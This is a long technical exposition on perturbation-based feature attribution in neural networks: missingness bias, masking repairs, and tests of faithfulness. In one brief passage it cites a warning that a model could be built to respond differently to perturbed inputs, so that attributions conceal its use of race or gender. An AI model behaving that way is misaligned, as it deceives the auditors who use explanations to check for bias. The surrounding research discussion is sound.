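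In a masking experiment, the network extrapolates and the analyst records its actual response, whereas in medicine the analyst extrapolates and may get the outcome wrong. The risk with masking is that the analyst then treats the response as evidence of how the network processes ordinary inputs.

For effects on the model's output, poor support is best understood as a change in the question. The user wanted to know which parts of a photograph the network relies on, but the experiment measured how the network responds to photographs that are half black. Trimming also changes the question, but it moves the analysis towards cases where both treatments are common, while heavy masking moves it away from the inputs the model normally handles.

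People disagree about how much this matters. Suppose two features always agree in the training data, and two networks have learned different functions:

| Input | Network A: x₁ | Network B: x₁ × x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), in the training data | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1), in the training data | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0), never in the training data | 1 | 0 |

Both networks fit the data perfectly. If we remove x₂ from the input (1, 1) by setting it to 0, its effect is 0 in network A and 1 in network B.

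On one view, an attribution should reveal that the networks compute different functions, which only the run on (1, 0) shows. The difference will also matter if the features ever stop agreeing, for instance because a sensor breaks. This view fits the case that Janzing and colleagues made for the marginal rule.

The opposing view is that the response to (1, 0) is weak evidence about the network's normal behaviour. Nothing in the training data favoured one function over the other, so the choice may have depended on the random initial weights, and retraining the network could give the other answer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* objects more broadly that attribution methods explain models whose training did nothing to make the explanations valid.

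Which view is more useful depends on how the score will be used. An engineer who wants to know what happens when a sensor fails should test (1, 0), because the model may receive that input. For an applicant who wants to know why a bank's model rejected them, an effect that appears only on impossible applications is weak evidence. Developers who can retrain the model with different random seeds can check whether the effect persists. An effect that appears in only some of the retrained networks still describes those networks, but it doesn't reflect anything they had to learn from the data.

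Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) warn in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* that someone could build a model to react differently to perturbed inputs, so that attributions hide its use of traits such as race or gender.

### Missingness bias in image classifiers

Poor support does most harm when it distorts predictions in a consistent direction. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) called this missingness bias and measured it on 10,000 ImageNet photographs in ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. The researchers divided each photograph into 196 patches and removed increasing numbers of them, either at random or in order of apparent importance. They blacked out the removed patches for the ResNet, but could leave them out entirely for the transformer because it processes an image as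 a set of patches.

Removing half of each photograph at random shifted the ResNet's predictions towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least important patches were removed first. Judged by how close in meaning they were to the original prediction, the ResNet's predictions had become largely irrelevant to the photograph by the time a quarter of it was black. The transformer kept its original prediction for much longer, and when its prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the original.

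This comparison changes both the network and the removal method. To separate their effects, Jain and colleagues also tried black patches on the transformer. The bias was smaller than in the ResNet but larger than when they left the patches out, so both the network and the method affect it. Other colours gave results similar to black. Blurring caused less bias, but Jain and colleagues could still roughly guess the class of a fully blurred photograph.

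Balasubramanian and Feizi (2023), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, note that a model can respond to a mask's shape as well as its unfamiliar colour.

The bias also affected attributions. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight replacement colours and compared the top-ranked patches. For the ResNet, these patches agreed across colours barely more than randomly chosen ones would. Some disagreement is legitimate, since each colour is a different version of the treatment, but agreement this low means the ranking depends more on the colour than on the photograph.

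They then ran a deletion test, blacking out the top-ranked patches. LIME's ranking for the ResNet did no better than a random one. This result is harder to interpret, because blacking out patches would soon change the ResNet's prediction whatever the ranking. The test can't identify a good explanation for this network, so the result doesn't show that every explanation was bad.

Bias in the masked responses doesn't always distort the ranking of patches. If each black patch lowered the score for "dog" by 0.01 regardless of what else was visible, every patch's effect would be 0.01 too high and the ranking would stay the same. The ranking is distorted when the bias depends on the pattern of black squares, or when the network's prediction has already switched to "crossword puzzle" and the remaining patches no longer make much difference.

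Deciding whether to hide each patch by a fair coin flip makes this worse. With 196 patches, coin flips practically never hide less than a quarter of the image, so they almost never produce the lightly masked inputs that are most familiar to the network. Nearly every mask falls in the range where the ResNet's predictions had little to do with the photograph. The choice of mask distribution therefore also determines how much of a score comes from unfamiliar inputs.

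### Measuring the bias in images, text and tables

Sridhar and colleagues are mainly concerned with correcting missingness bias, but they also measured it in three types of medical data. Their measure compares how often the model predicts each class before and after masking. Let P(c) be the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to class c, and Q(c) the share after features have been masked at random. The missingness bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

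Σ Q(c) × log(Q(c)/P(c))

where the sum runs over all classes. It is zero if the shares don't change. If a model labels half of all complete scans "healthy" but 80% of masked ones, the bias is 0.8 × log(1.6) + 0.2 × log(0.4), or about 0.19. Averaged over different masking rates, the results were:

| Data | Model | Stand-in for removed features | Missingness bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sets of medical images | Vision transformer | Black patches | 0.12 to 0.19 |
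| Two sets of medical exam questions | Llama 3.1 8B | The string "UNKWORDS" | 0.16 to 0.19 |
| Three sets of medical records | XGBoost, a model built from decision trees | The column's mean | 0.10 to 0.12 |

The bias affected all three types of data and depended strongly on the share of features masked. The image results also show that vision transformers can be affected when the analyst paints patches black.

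However, the measure doesn't separate distortion caused by the removal operation from the ordinary loss of information. Suppose 70% of scans are healthy and a perfect classifier gets a completely black image. It predicts "healthy" every time, so the measure is log(1/0.7), or about 0.36, even though "healthy" is the best prediction without any information from the scan. Comparing average predicted probabilities instead of predicted classes would avoid this, because a perfect classifier would give the black image a 30% probability of a tumour, which matches the average over complete scans.

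One of their experiments on brain scans partly addresses this. They avoided masking the central patches, which were the most likely to contain a tumour, and the predictions still shifted towards "healthy". Lost evidence is a less likely explanation here because most of the tumours should have remained visible.

The measure can also miss errors that cancel out. If masking changed 30 tumour predictions to "healthy" and 30 healthy predictions to "tumour", the shares would stay the same and the measured bias would be zero, even though 60 patients' predictions had changed.

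## Making masked inputs familiar to the model

When masking distorts a model's predictions, an analyst can train the model on masked inputs, change how its layers handle the masked parts, fill those parts with realistic content, or correct the outputs afterwards. All four repairs can reduce missingness bias, but they also change the experiment, so a score that looks more sensible after a repair may measure something different from the original score.

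### Training on masked inputs

The most direct repair is to add masked inputs to the training data, which widens the model's support. Sridhar and colleagues fine-tuned medical models on inputs where each feature had a one-in-two chance of removal. They then measured how much masking still shifted the shares of predicted classes:

| Data | Missingness bias after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Three sets of medical images | 0.0007 to 0.027 |
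| Two sets of medical exam questions | 0.15 to 0.17 |
| Three sets of medical records | 0.006 to 0.007 |

Without fine-tuning, the bias was 0.17 on one set of images and 0.10 on one set of records. Far more bias remained for text than for images or records.

Training on masked images may also fix only part of the problem. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested a ResNet-50 trained on images with grey areas. The network handled grey patches well, but for classes such as sunglasses it still seemed to recognise the hidden object from the outline of the grey area. They doubt that more training would easily fix this.

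They also object that a retrained model is only a surrogate for the original. This matters even if the two models agree on every complete input. Take the earlier model that returns x₁ and ignores x₂, with features that agree in 90% of the data. If we retrain it with a placeholder for missing values, it learns to guess x₁ from x₂ whenever x₁ is missing. For the input (1, 1), the outputs are:

| Features retained | Original model, 0 as stand-in | Retrained model, placeholder |
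|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.9 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley value of x₂ rises from 0 to 0.2, the same value the conditional rule gave. Comparing the two models' accuracy on complete inputs wouldn't reveal the change. The new score shows that x₂ carries information about the output, but not that the original model uses x₂.

This objection disappears if the developer deploys the model that trained on masked inputs. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, go further and make the explanation part of the model's output. Their network has a second output that scores each feature between 0 and 1, and the features above a threshold form the explanation. In training, the network runs twice on each example, first on the complete input and then with everything outside the explanation replaced. It minimises

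prediction error + λ × (disagreement between the two runs) + ξ × (sum of the feature scores)

where λ and ξ are weights that the developer chooses. The second term rewards explanations that preserve the prediction, and the third keeps them short. The replacement can be a fixed baseline, a random draw, or the result of an adversarial search for values that change the prediction. Bassan and colleagues report short explanations that preserve the prediction, with accuracy comparable to that of ordinary training.

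They prefer this to masking arbitrary features, which may hide essential ones and harm the model. However, their method may violate ignorability. The same network picks the features and predicts from them, so it could learn to signal the class through the positions it keeps, as L2X did with handwritten digits. None of the three terms penalises this. Arbitrary masks avoid the problem because they carry no information about the class.

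### A language model trained with gaps

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* makes model support a formal requirement. Its definition of a faithful attribution has two parts. The scores must predict the effects of interventions to within a tolerance ξ:

|observed change in output − predicted change| ≤ ξ

The interventions must also belong to a family that the model was trained on, a requirement the paper calls validity. By this definition, replacing words with zeros is invalid for a model that was never trained on such inputs, even if the scores predict the effects perfectly.

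The paper's own model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on masked text. Users get this same model, so no surrogate is needed to compute the scores. But the scores still depend on what the model can infer from context. If it can guess "York" in "New York City" from the words on either side, masking "York" will hardly change the output.

The paper scores input tokens with integrated gradients, following a path from the mask token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it in the model) to the real token's embedding. The model has trained only on the two ends of this path, although the paper describes the whole path as states seen in training. A point halfway along is a blend of mask and word that the model has never received. Running the model once with the token and once with the mask avoids these blends, and the paper itself defines input attribution as the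 difference between those two runs.

Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The paper's four interpretability metrics all concern the concepts inside the model. For example, the model's concept module accounted for about 88% of the total size of the contributions to its output scores. None of the metrics measures whether the scores for input tokens predict the effects of masking.

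Training on masked text also hurt the model's performance. As the schedule moved from light to heavy masking, scores on two benchmarks peaked about halfway through. The score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, then fell by roughly a quarter from its peak, which the developers attribute to overly aggressive masking. Heavy masking also prepares a model poorly for analyses that remove one word from a complete sentence, because the training text is rarely close to complete.

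### Removing features inside the network

A vision transformer can process an image with some patches left out, so no replacement colour is needed. Jain and colleagues did this with ImageNet photographs. Each remaining patch carries a code for its position, so the network still has the layout. Leaving patches out still shifts attention weight to the remaining ones, and that shift becomes part of the measured effect.

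A model that accepts missing values doesn't necessarily handle them well. When Sridhar and colleagues blocked attention to the removed patches in a vision transformer, the bias on one set of medical images fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. XGBoost, the tree-based model in their tests, has built-in support for missing values, but using it raised the bias on one set of records from 0.10 to 0.21. A likely reason is that XGBoost sends missing values down a default branch at each split. If the training records had no missing values, the data didn't determine which branch to use.

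#### Layer masking

Convolutional networks need a complete grid of pixels. In 2023, Balasubramanian and Feizi proposed layer masking, which hides the removed area again at every layer. At each convolutional or pooling layer, the method:

1. sets the removed cells to zero;
2. fills the cells along the edge of the gap with the average of their retained neighbours, and works inwards until this border is as wide as the layer's filter;
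3. runs the layer;
4. updates the mask, counting an output cell as retained if any cell that fed into it was retained.

Near the end, where the network averages over the whole image, layer masking averages over the retained cells only.

With layer masking, ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet (the share of images for which the right class scores highest) stayed above 70% when up to half of each image's 16-by-16-pixel patches were removed at random. Averaged over all shares of removed patches, accuracy was 58%, compared with 24% for grey patches and 18% for black ones. Layer masking also improved LIME's rankings of patches. After Balasubramanian and Feizi greyed out the 20 top-ranked patches, the network classified 33% of photographs correctly if LIME had used layer masking, compared with 61% if it had used grey patches and 70% if it had used black ones.

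They also tested whether the mask's shape revealed the object. They hid each object behind a mask of the same shape, then cut the mask into four pieces and moved the pieces to opposite corners. Layer masking had the lowest average accuracy with the outline intact and the highest with the pieces scattered, so its masks probably revealed the least through their shape. Black masks sometimes misled the network, which often predicted "black grouse" when one hid a prairie grouse.

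Layer masking still has a replacement rule, because it fills the border with averages. When the border was filled with zeros instead, average accuracy across the tests fell from 0.56 to 0.45, barely above the 0.44 for grey patches. The one-version assumption therefore applies to padding inside the network as well as to colours in the image.

#### Activation-Deactivation

Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, point out that layer masking can change a network's output even when the mask hides nothing. That would alter the response to the full input, which is used to calculate every removal effect. Their tool for convolutional networks, ConvAD, provably leaves this response unchanged. It runs the network on the original image and, at checkpoints between layers, sets internal values to zero if they come from the removed area. It identifies these values by comparing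 the share of each value's inputs that the mask retains with a threshold.

At the edge of the mask, a filter three pixels wide can cover one retained column and two removed ones, and with a threshold of zero its output still passes to the next layer. The masked response can then depend on the values of removed features, which its definition rules out. A higher threshold lets less removed content through but also discards retained pixels.

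Chanchal and colleagues used ConvAD and several replacement colours to find small sets of pixels that were enough for the model to predict a given class. They pasted each set onto 100 plain backgrounds and counted how often the model still predicted that class. ConvAD's sets were 30% to 40% more robust on average, but they were often larger. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the sets that preserved 90% of the original confidence covered 24% of the image with ConvAD and 13% with an average colour. A larger piece of the photograph should keep its predicted class on more backgrounds whatever the method, so size may explain part of the advantage.

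### Filling gaps with plausible content

Generative infilling, also called inpainting, makes the masked input realistic without changing the model. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) lists medical uses such as removing tumours from scans and replacing lesions with healthy-looking tissue.

*Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) adds infilling to LIME. Its method, LILI, hides random segments of a photograph and fills the gaps with a network called LaMa. In a photograph of a band-aid, LILI ranked the band-aid first, but LIME did not with any of eight fixed colour rules.

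One measure of realism is the distance between an image classifier's internal activations on real and altered photographs, with lower distances being more realistic. The distance was 6.7 for LILI, 30.5 for LIME's usual average colours and 56.5 for an older infilling method, so infilling isn't always more realistic than a plain colour. The distance doesn't show whether the evidence is gone, because a tool that perfectly restored every hidden object would score almost zero.

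LaMa did restore some masked objects. In one photograph, it rebuilt three rose hips from traces left at the edge of the mask. Widening the mask by eight pixels hid the traces, so LaMa painted background instead, and the classifier's confidence dropped sharply. But a wider mask also removes parts of neighbouring segments that the analyst has recorded as retained. On the paper's measure of explanation quality, widening by three pixels gave the best average, and widening by eight was worse than not widening at all.

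Infilling can restore evidence even without such traces. Balasubramanian and Feizi note that if a mask hides a dog's snout, the generator may draw another snout because that is what is most likely to be there.

The replacement for one feature also depends on which others stay. Suppose a model adds two features, x₁ + x₂, each 0 or 1 with equal probability and always equal in the data. For the input (1, 1), the output is 2. If we remove only x₁, a good infilling tool replaces it with 1 to match x₂, and the output stays at 2. The same happens if we remove only x₂. If we remove both, the tool draws (0, 0) or (1, 1) with equal probability, for an average output of 1. The effect of x₁ is therefore 0 when x₂ stays and +1 when x₂ is removed, which gives an interaction of −1 even though the model is additive. If each removed feature were drawn from its marginal distribution instead, the effect would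 be +0.5 in both cases.

SUTVA can still hold here if the treatment is defined as the complete mask together with the infilling rule, but not if it is defined only as "removing x₁", because the effect of removing x₁ depends on the whole mask. Lindl and colleagues suspect that this dependence is one reason LILI's rankings were slightly less stable than LIME's. Agreement between repeated runs was 0.85 for LILI and 0.89 for LIME, where 1 is perfect. An explanation took about 12 seconds with LILI and 4 with LIME.

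Infilling tools also add content of their own. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses a text-to-image model to steer the filled area towards the class the classifier ranks second. It fills no more than half of each image, because the generator often just adds another object when the area is larger. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), which studies how people and vision-language models describe scenes after an object is removed, treats the generator as a possible confound. As its main check, it recreated every altered image with a very different generator, and the gap between people and models remained. Attribution studies could run the same check, although two generators may share a tendency, such as redrawing snouts.

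More realistic inputs don't always give better attributions. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) studied versions of integrated gradients that use a generative model to choose both the starting image and the path from it to the photograph. They tested the two choices separately on three datasets and two classifiers. Straightening the generated paths did no harm and sometimes helped. Shuffling the starting images among the photographs improved the deletion score in every setting. The best method overall averaged straight paths from random noise, without a generator. The experiments concern gradient paths rather than masks, and the deletion test has its own problem of what to put in place of deleted pixels. Even so, the results are a good reason to change one component of a repair at a time when testing it.

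### Correcting the outputs

Sridhar and colleagues leave both the model and the replacement as they are and correct the output. Their method, MCal, works on logits, the raw class scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. To fit it, the analyst:

1. runs the model on a collection of complete inputs and records each predicted class;
2. masks a given share of the features at random, runs the model again and records the logits z;
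3. finds the matrix W and the vector b for which the corrected logits, Wz + b, best predict the classes from step 1;
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 for other shares of masked features.

When LIME or SHAP runs the model on a masked input, MCal applies the correction for the nearest masked share of the input. Suppose masking half of a brain scan always adds 2 to the logit for "healthy". If a half-masked scan has logits of 3 for "healthy" and 2 for "tumour", the model's probability for "healthy" is 73%. Subtracting 2 from the "healthy" logit gives logits of 1 and 2, which makes the probability for "tumour" 73%.

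Step 3 finds the W and b that minimize cross-entropy, the average of −log(p), where p is the corrected probability of the recorded class. This loss is convex in W and b, so the fit can't get stuck in an inferior local minimum. In one test of different sample sizes, every fit finished within five seconds.

On one set of medical images, MCal reduced the bias from 0.17 to 0.009, and on one set of records from 0.10 to 0.00002. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all the logits by one number, had almost no effect because it can't change which class has the highest logit, and the bias measure counts only predicted classes. MCal didn't lower accuracy. It often did better than retraining when it had a separate correction for each share of masked features, but typically did worse with a single correction for all of them.

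Sridhar and colleagues call the bias "superficial" because such a simple correction removes so much of it. That description fits the shares of predicted classes, but a bias near zero doesn't show that MCal has restored each individual prediction. MCal receives only the logits, so if a masked tumour scan and a masked healthy scan produce the same logits, its output is the same for both.

MCal also changes the outcome. Its target is the class that the model predicted on the complete input, whether the model was 60% or 99% confident. The corrected output therefore estimates how likely the model is to predict a class on the complete input, rather than the probability it would assign to that class. When the inputs are complete, the target is the class with the highest logit, so scaling up all the logits always lowers the loss. The loss therefore has no minimum in this case, even though it is convex,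 and the fitted correction can make the model look too certain.

Using different corrections for different amounts of masking can also distort a patch's estimated effect. Suppose an image has 196 patches and the correction depends on the fraction hidden, rounded to the nearest sixteenth. A mask that hides 18 patches then gets a different correction from one that hides 19, and the apparent effect of the nineteenth patch includes the difference between the two corrections.

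On brain scans, the patches that LIME and SHAP ranked highest preserved more of the model's confidence after calibration with MCal than before. Some of that gain doesn't depend on the rankings, because MCal pushes masked predictions towards the original class whichever patches remain. Repeating the test with randomly chosen patches would show how much of the gain comes from better rankings.

MCal needs logits, which some commercial language models don't provide. With m classes it fits m² + m parameters, which is 20 for four types of brain scan but about a million for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. With that many parameters and too few examples, it can overfit. Sridhar and colleagues suggest penalising large parameter values or letting each corrected logit depend only on the corresponding original logit, which reduces the number of parameters to 2m.

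The table compares the repairs by what they change and what they require:

| Repair | Model | Replacement | Estimand | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on masked inputs | New weights | Can stay the same | Effect on the retrained model's output | Weights and training data | Fine-tuning or full training |
| Token dropping | Same weights, fewer patches | No patch at all | Effect relative to a missing patch | Model code | Some programming, less computation per run |
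| Layer masking | Same weights, altered layers | Averages of neighbouring values | Effect in the altered network | Model internals | Changes throughout the network |
| ConvAD | Same weights, added checkpoints | Zeros inside the network | Effect of switching off internal values | Model internals | Changes throughout the network |
| Infilling | Unchanged | Generated content | Effect relative to plausible content | Inputs and outputs, plus a generator | About three times LIME's running time with LILI |
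| MCal | Unchanged, with a correction added | Unchanged | Effect on the corrected output | Logits for complete and masked inputs | Extra model runs and seconds of fitting |

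## Testing attributions against new interventions

A repaired attribution can look more sensible than the original and still predict the model's behaviour badly. If the scores are causal effects, they should help predict how the model responds to masks that were not used to compute them. Anyone who can run the model can check this.

### Masks held out of the fit

A held-out-mask test has four steps:

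1. Fix the replacement rule, the output scale and the mask distribution.
2. Run the model on a random set of masks and compute the scores.
3. Turn the scores into a prediction for any mask, usually by adding the scores of the retained features to a constant.
4. Run the model on fresh masks and report the prediction error separately for each number of retained features.

The breakdown in step 4 matters because masking features by fair coin flips almost never leaves an input nearly complete, so an overall average would hide large errors on the inputs most like the one the user asked about.

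The review "not very good" has too few masks to hold any out, but it shows how much error remains when the scores are exact. The table gives the mean absolute error of three predictions. The first uses the regression whose coefficients are the Banzhaf values. The second adds Shapley values to the empty review's 0.50. The third uses the same regression as the first, plus a term for the interaction between "not" and "good".

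| Words retained | Banzhaf regression | Shapley sum | Regression with one interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.175 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.155 | 0.233 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.168 | 0.287 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 0.215 | 0 | 0.045 |

The regression explains 63% of the variance in the eight responses, and adding the single interaction raises this to 99%. The Shapley sum matches the model's output for the empty and full reviews by construction, but it predicts 0.55 for "very good", which the model scores at 0.96. A correct total is therefore weak evidence that the attributions are faithful to the model. Sarpong and Commey note that some evaluations still use this property as a metric, and that methods designed to satisfy it pass trivially.

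The pattern of errors can help to locate a problem. These diagnoses are inferences from the potential-outcomes framework, not a published protocol:

| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Large errors even on the masks used for fitting | Interactions that the scores leave out |
| Small errors on those masks, large ones on fresh masks | Too few masks, or noisy responses |
| Large errors only at certain numbers of retained features | Few such masks in the fit, or a network that responds differently to unfamiliar inputs |
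| Large errors only under another replacement rule | Scores that hold for one version of removal |

An average effect can be correct even if it fails the test, just as LIME's coefficients can be correct when its linear model fits poorly. An analyst can check the average by estimating it again from a new sample of contexts.

*ProxySPEX* (2025) runs this kind of test on 1,000 held-out masks per input. For an input with 100 features, it fits explanations to about 1,300 to 5,300 other masks. Its explanations include interactions, and they keep improving with more masks after LASSO, a linear regression that drops small coefficients, stops improving. *SPEX* (2025) also found that explanations with interactions were significantly more faithful than LIME and Banzhaf values, the most faithful additive methods it tested.

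A harder test changes the type of intervention as well. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attribution scores for 116 features inside a model with the effects of steering, which changes those features' activations directly. In the linear arm of the experiment, the size of a feature's SHAP score gave some indication of the size of its effect (correlation 0.26), but the scores did not indicate the effect's direction (correlation −0.05, not statistically significant).

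### Insertion and deletion curves

The most common tests check only the feature ranking. An insertion curve plots the probability of the original class as features are restored to an empty input, from the highest-ranked to the lowest. A deletion curve plots the same probability as features are removed from the full input, usually in the same order. A good ranking should give a large area under the insertion curve and a small area under the deletion curve.

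In the three-word review, the original class is "negative", with a probability of 0.90. Removal from the full input ranks the words "not", "good", "very" by how much they support that class. Banzhaf and Shapley values both rank them "not", "very", "good". The curves are:

| Ranking | Insertion | Mean | Deletion | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not, good, very | 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.04, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.35 |
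| not, very, good | 0.60, 0.60, 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.04, 0.10, 0.50 | 0.21 |

The first ranking does better on insertion, and the second does better on deletion. Each curve follows a single chain of masks determined by the ranking, and the chains pass through different contexts. The curves also depend only on the order of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten would leave them unchanged, so they can't confirm that the effect of "not" is −0.44.

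Every point on a deletion or insertion curve except the full input is a response to a masked input, so the curve depends on the replacement rule and is subject to any missingness bias. A deletion curve may fall quickly because the top-ranked patches mattered, or because the black squares that replaced them disrupted the network's output. Comparing it with a curve for a random order helps to separate the two explanations. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) made this comparison for 30 sales series and found that the attribution order beat random order by an average of 0.22 on deletion and 0.27 on insertion. The insertion gap had a standard deviation of 0.44 across series, so if the gaps were roughly normal, random order would have done better on insertion for about a quarter of the series.

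Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, optimise the insertion and deletion curves directly. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to rank an image's pixels. Each training step draws a random number k, keeps the k top-ranked pixels and rewards the ranking network if the frozen classifier still predicts the original class. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers, Ra-NEM's insertion area minus its deletion area averaged 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE. Ra-NEM came first on three classifiers and fifth on the other.

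For one of those classifiers, they repeated the evaluation with different replacements:

| Replacement in the test | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Random noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Blurring | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

The order of the methods stays the same, but Ra-NEM's lead over RISE shrinks from 0.20 with zeros to 0.06 with blur. Ra-NEM was trained with noise, zeros and blur, so the table doesn't show how well its rankings would do with a new replacement, such as generated infill. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its results over black, mean and blurred replacements. This makes the results less dependent on any one replacement, but the average can hide that a method does well with only one of them.

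Møller and colleagues state that the areas under the two curves carry the same information if both use the same replacement. This is true of their formula, which removes the lowest-ranked features first, but not of the usual deletion test, as the three-word review shows.

Their proof that the best ranking also gives the best subset of every size assumes that the best set of n features always belongs to the best set of n + 1, which they concede is arguably unrealistic. In a review containing "boring", "not" and "good", "boring" may be the best single word for a negative verdict, but the best pair is "not good", so no single ranking can give both.

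### A limit on complete and linear methods

Users often ask a different question from the one that masking answers, such as whether a slightly higher income would improve an applicant's chance of a loan. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large class of methods can do no better than guessing at such questions. The class covers methods with two properties, which SHAP and integrated gradients both have:

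- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over a baseline distribution.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score is the score it would get from its own function alone.

An example with one feature shows the problem. The feature is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Model A returns the feature's value. Model B's output rises by 3 per unit until the feature reaches 0.5, then falls by 1 per unit. Both models return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method gives the feature a score of +1 in both. But raising the feature from 1 to 1.1 raises A's output by 0.1 and lowers B's by 0.1.

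The theorem generalises this. It assumes that the baseline distribution includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions like B. Ordinary neural networks satisfy this. Suppose a user applies some rule to the score to decide whether the model is rising or falling near the input. Sensitivity is the rule's lowest chance of recognising a falling model, over all falling models, and specificity is its lowest chance of recognising a rising one. For every possible rule,

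specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip does equally well. The same limit applies to deciding whether the output responds to small changes in a feature at all.

The +1 is still the correct effect of moving the feature from 0 to 1, but it is wrong to use it as the effect of moving from 1 to 1.1. Dropping completeness or linearity wouldn't prevent that error, since occlusion also compares only the input and the replacement, and gives +1 for both models.

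The theorem concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They found the true answers by changing each feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did well on images.

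Estimating the stated effect directly avoids the problem, because the analyst observes the answer instead of inferring it from another effect. One extra run at 1.1 distinguishes A from B. To find out whether a model responds to a feature anywhere in a range, the analyst can test n random values. If the output can't change faster than L per unit, the probability of detecting a response of size ε within a distance δ is at least

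1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and is about 20,000 for ten features.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, argue that the theorem doesn't apply to their method, which learns a ranking of a language model's internal components by optimising a user-specified task. This seems right, but the ranking could still be inaccurate and needs testing on new interventions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) dismisses the theorem as an unsurprising result about highly non-linear models, but the problem arises even in Model B, which has only two straight pieces. *Sum-of-Parts* also proves a separate impossibility result for a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

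### Watermarks that stop being informative

One well-known success for attribution is a map that highlighted a photographer's watermark in an image given to a classifier for horses and cars. The watermark was more common in one class, so the map seemed to show that the network had learned a shortcut. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether such maps would highlight a watermark even if it were useless for classification.

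The experiment used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs to make three training sets. In the confounded set, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. In the balanced set, it appeared on half of each. The third set had no watermarks. For each set, 25 convolutional networks were trained with different data splits and starting weights.

They then ran every network on test photographs with and without the watermark and applied five attribution methods: deconvolution, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). For each map they divided the average absolute score of the watermark's pixels by the average for the whole image, so 1 means ordinary importance. The results for integrated gradients, averaged over cats and dogs, appear beside the networks' AUROC, the chance that a network ranks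 a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph:

| Watermarks in training | Importance with watermark | Importance without | AUROC, no watermarks | AUROC, watermarks on a random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 1.85 | 1.11 | 86.3% | 79.0% |
| Balanced | 1.68 | 1.04 | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| None | 2.38 | 1.19 | 89.8% | 87.1% |

Across the five methods, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, while the difference between confounded and balanced training explained only 2% to 3%. The watermark received the most importance in networks trained without it. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network, also gave the watermark 1.6 to 1.8 times the average. A second experiment varied the brightness of whole photographs, and four of the five methods gave more importance to the lightness channel in brighter images, regardless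 of how the network was trained. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect how visually salient a feature is.

This is strong evidence against using such maps to detect shortcuts. It is less clear whether it also refutes a causal reading, because a feature can affect the output without carrying any information about the label. In the diabetes example, carbohydrate was unrelated to the disease, but a good model still needed it to interpret the glucose reading. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* objects that many attribution methods, and even the pixel-flipping test of faithfulness, give importance to suppressors, but they should do so if they are meant to measure effects on the output.

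The balanced networks might therefore have been responding to the watermark too, but the AUROC figures suggest that the responses differed in strength. Adding watermarks to a random half of the test photographs lowered AUROC by 7.3 points for the confounded networks, 0.7 for the balanced ones and 2.7 for the others. The importance scores don't follow that order, so they seem to be a poor guide to how strongly different networks respond.

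The comparison is indirect. AUROC measures how a network ranks photographs, not how much the watermark changes its output for each one. The importance measure also discards signs, so a watermark whose pixels all push the output towards "dog" can score the same as one whose pixels' effects cancel out. A direct test would subtract each network's output for the unmarked photograph from its output for the marked one. Clark and colleagues created all these pairs but report only the attributions and the AUROC. None of their five methods masks features, so the results don't show how well occlusion or RISE would have performed.

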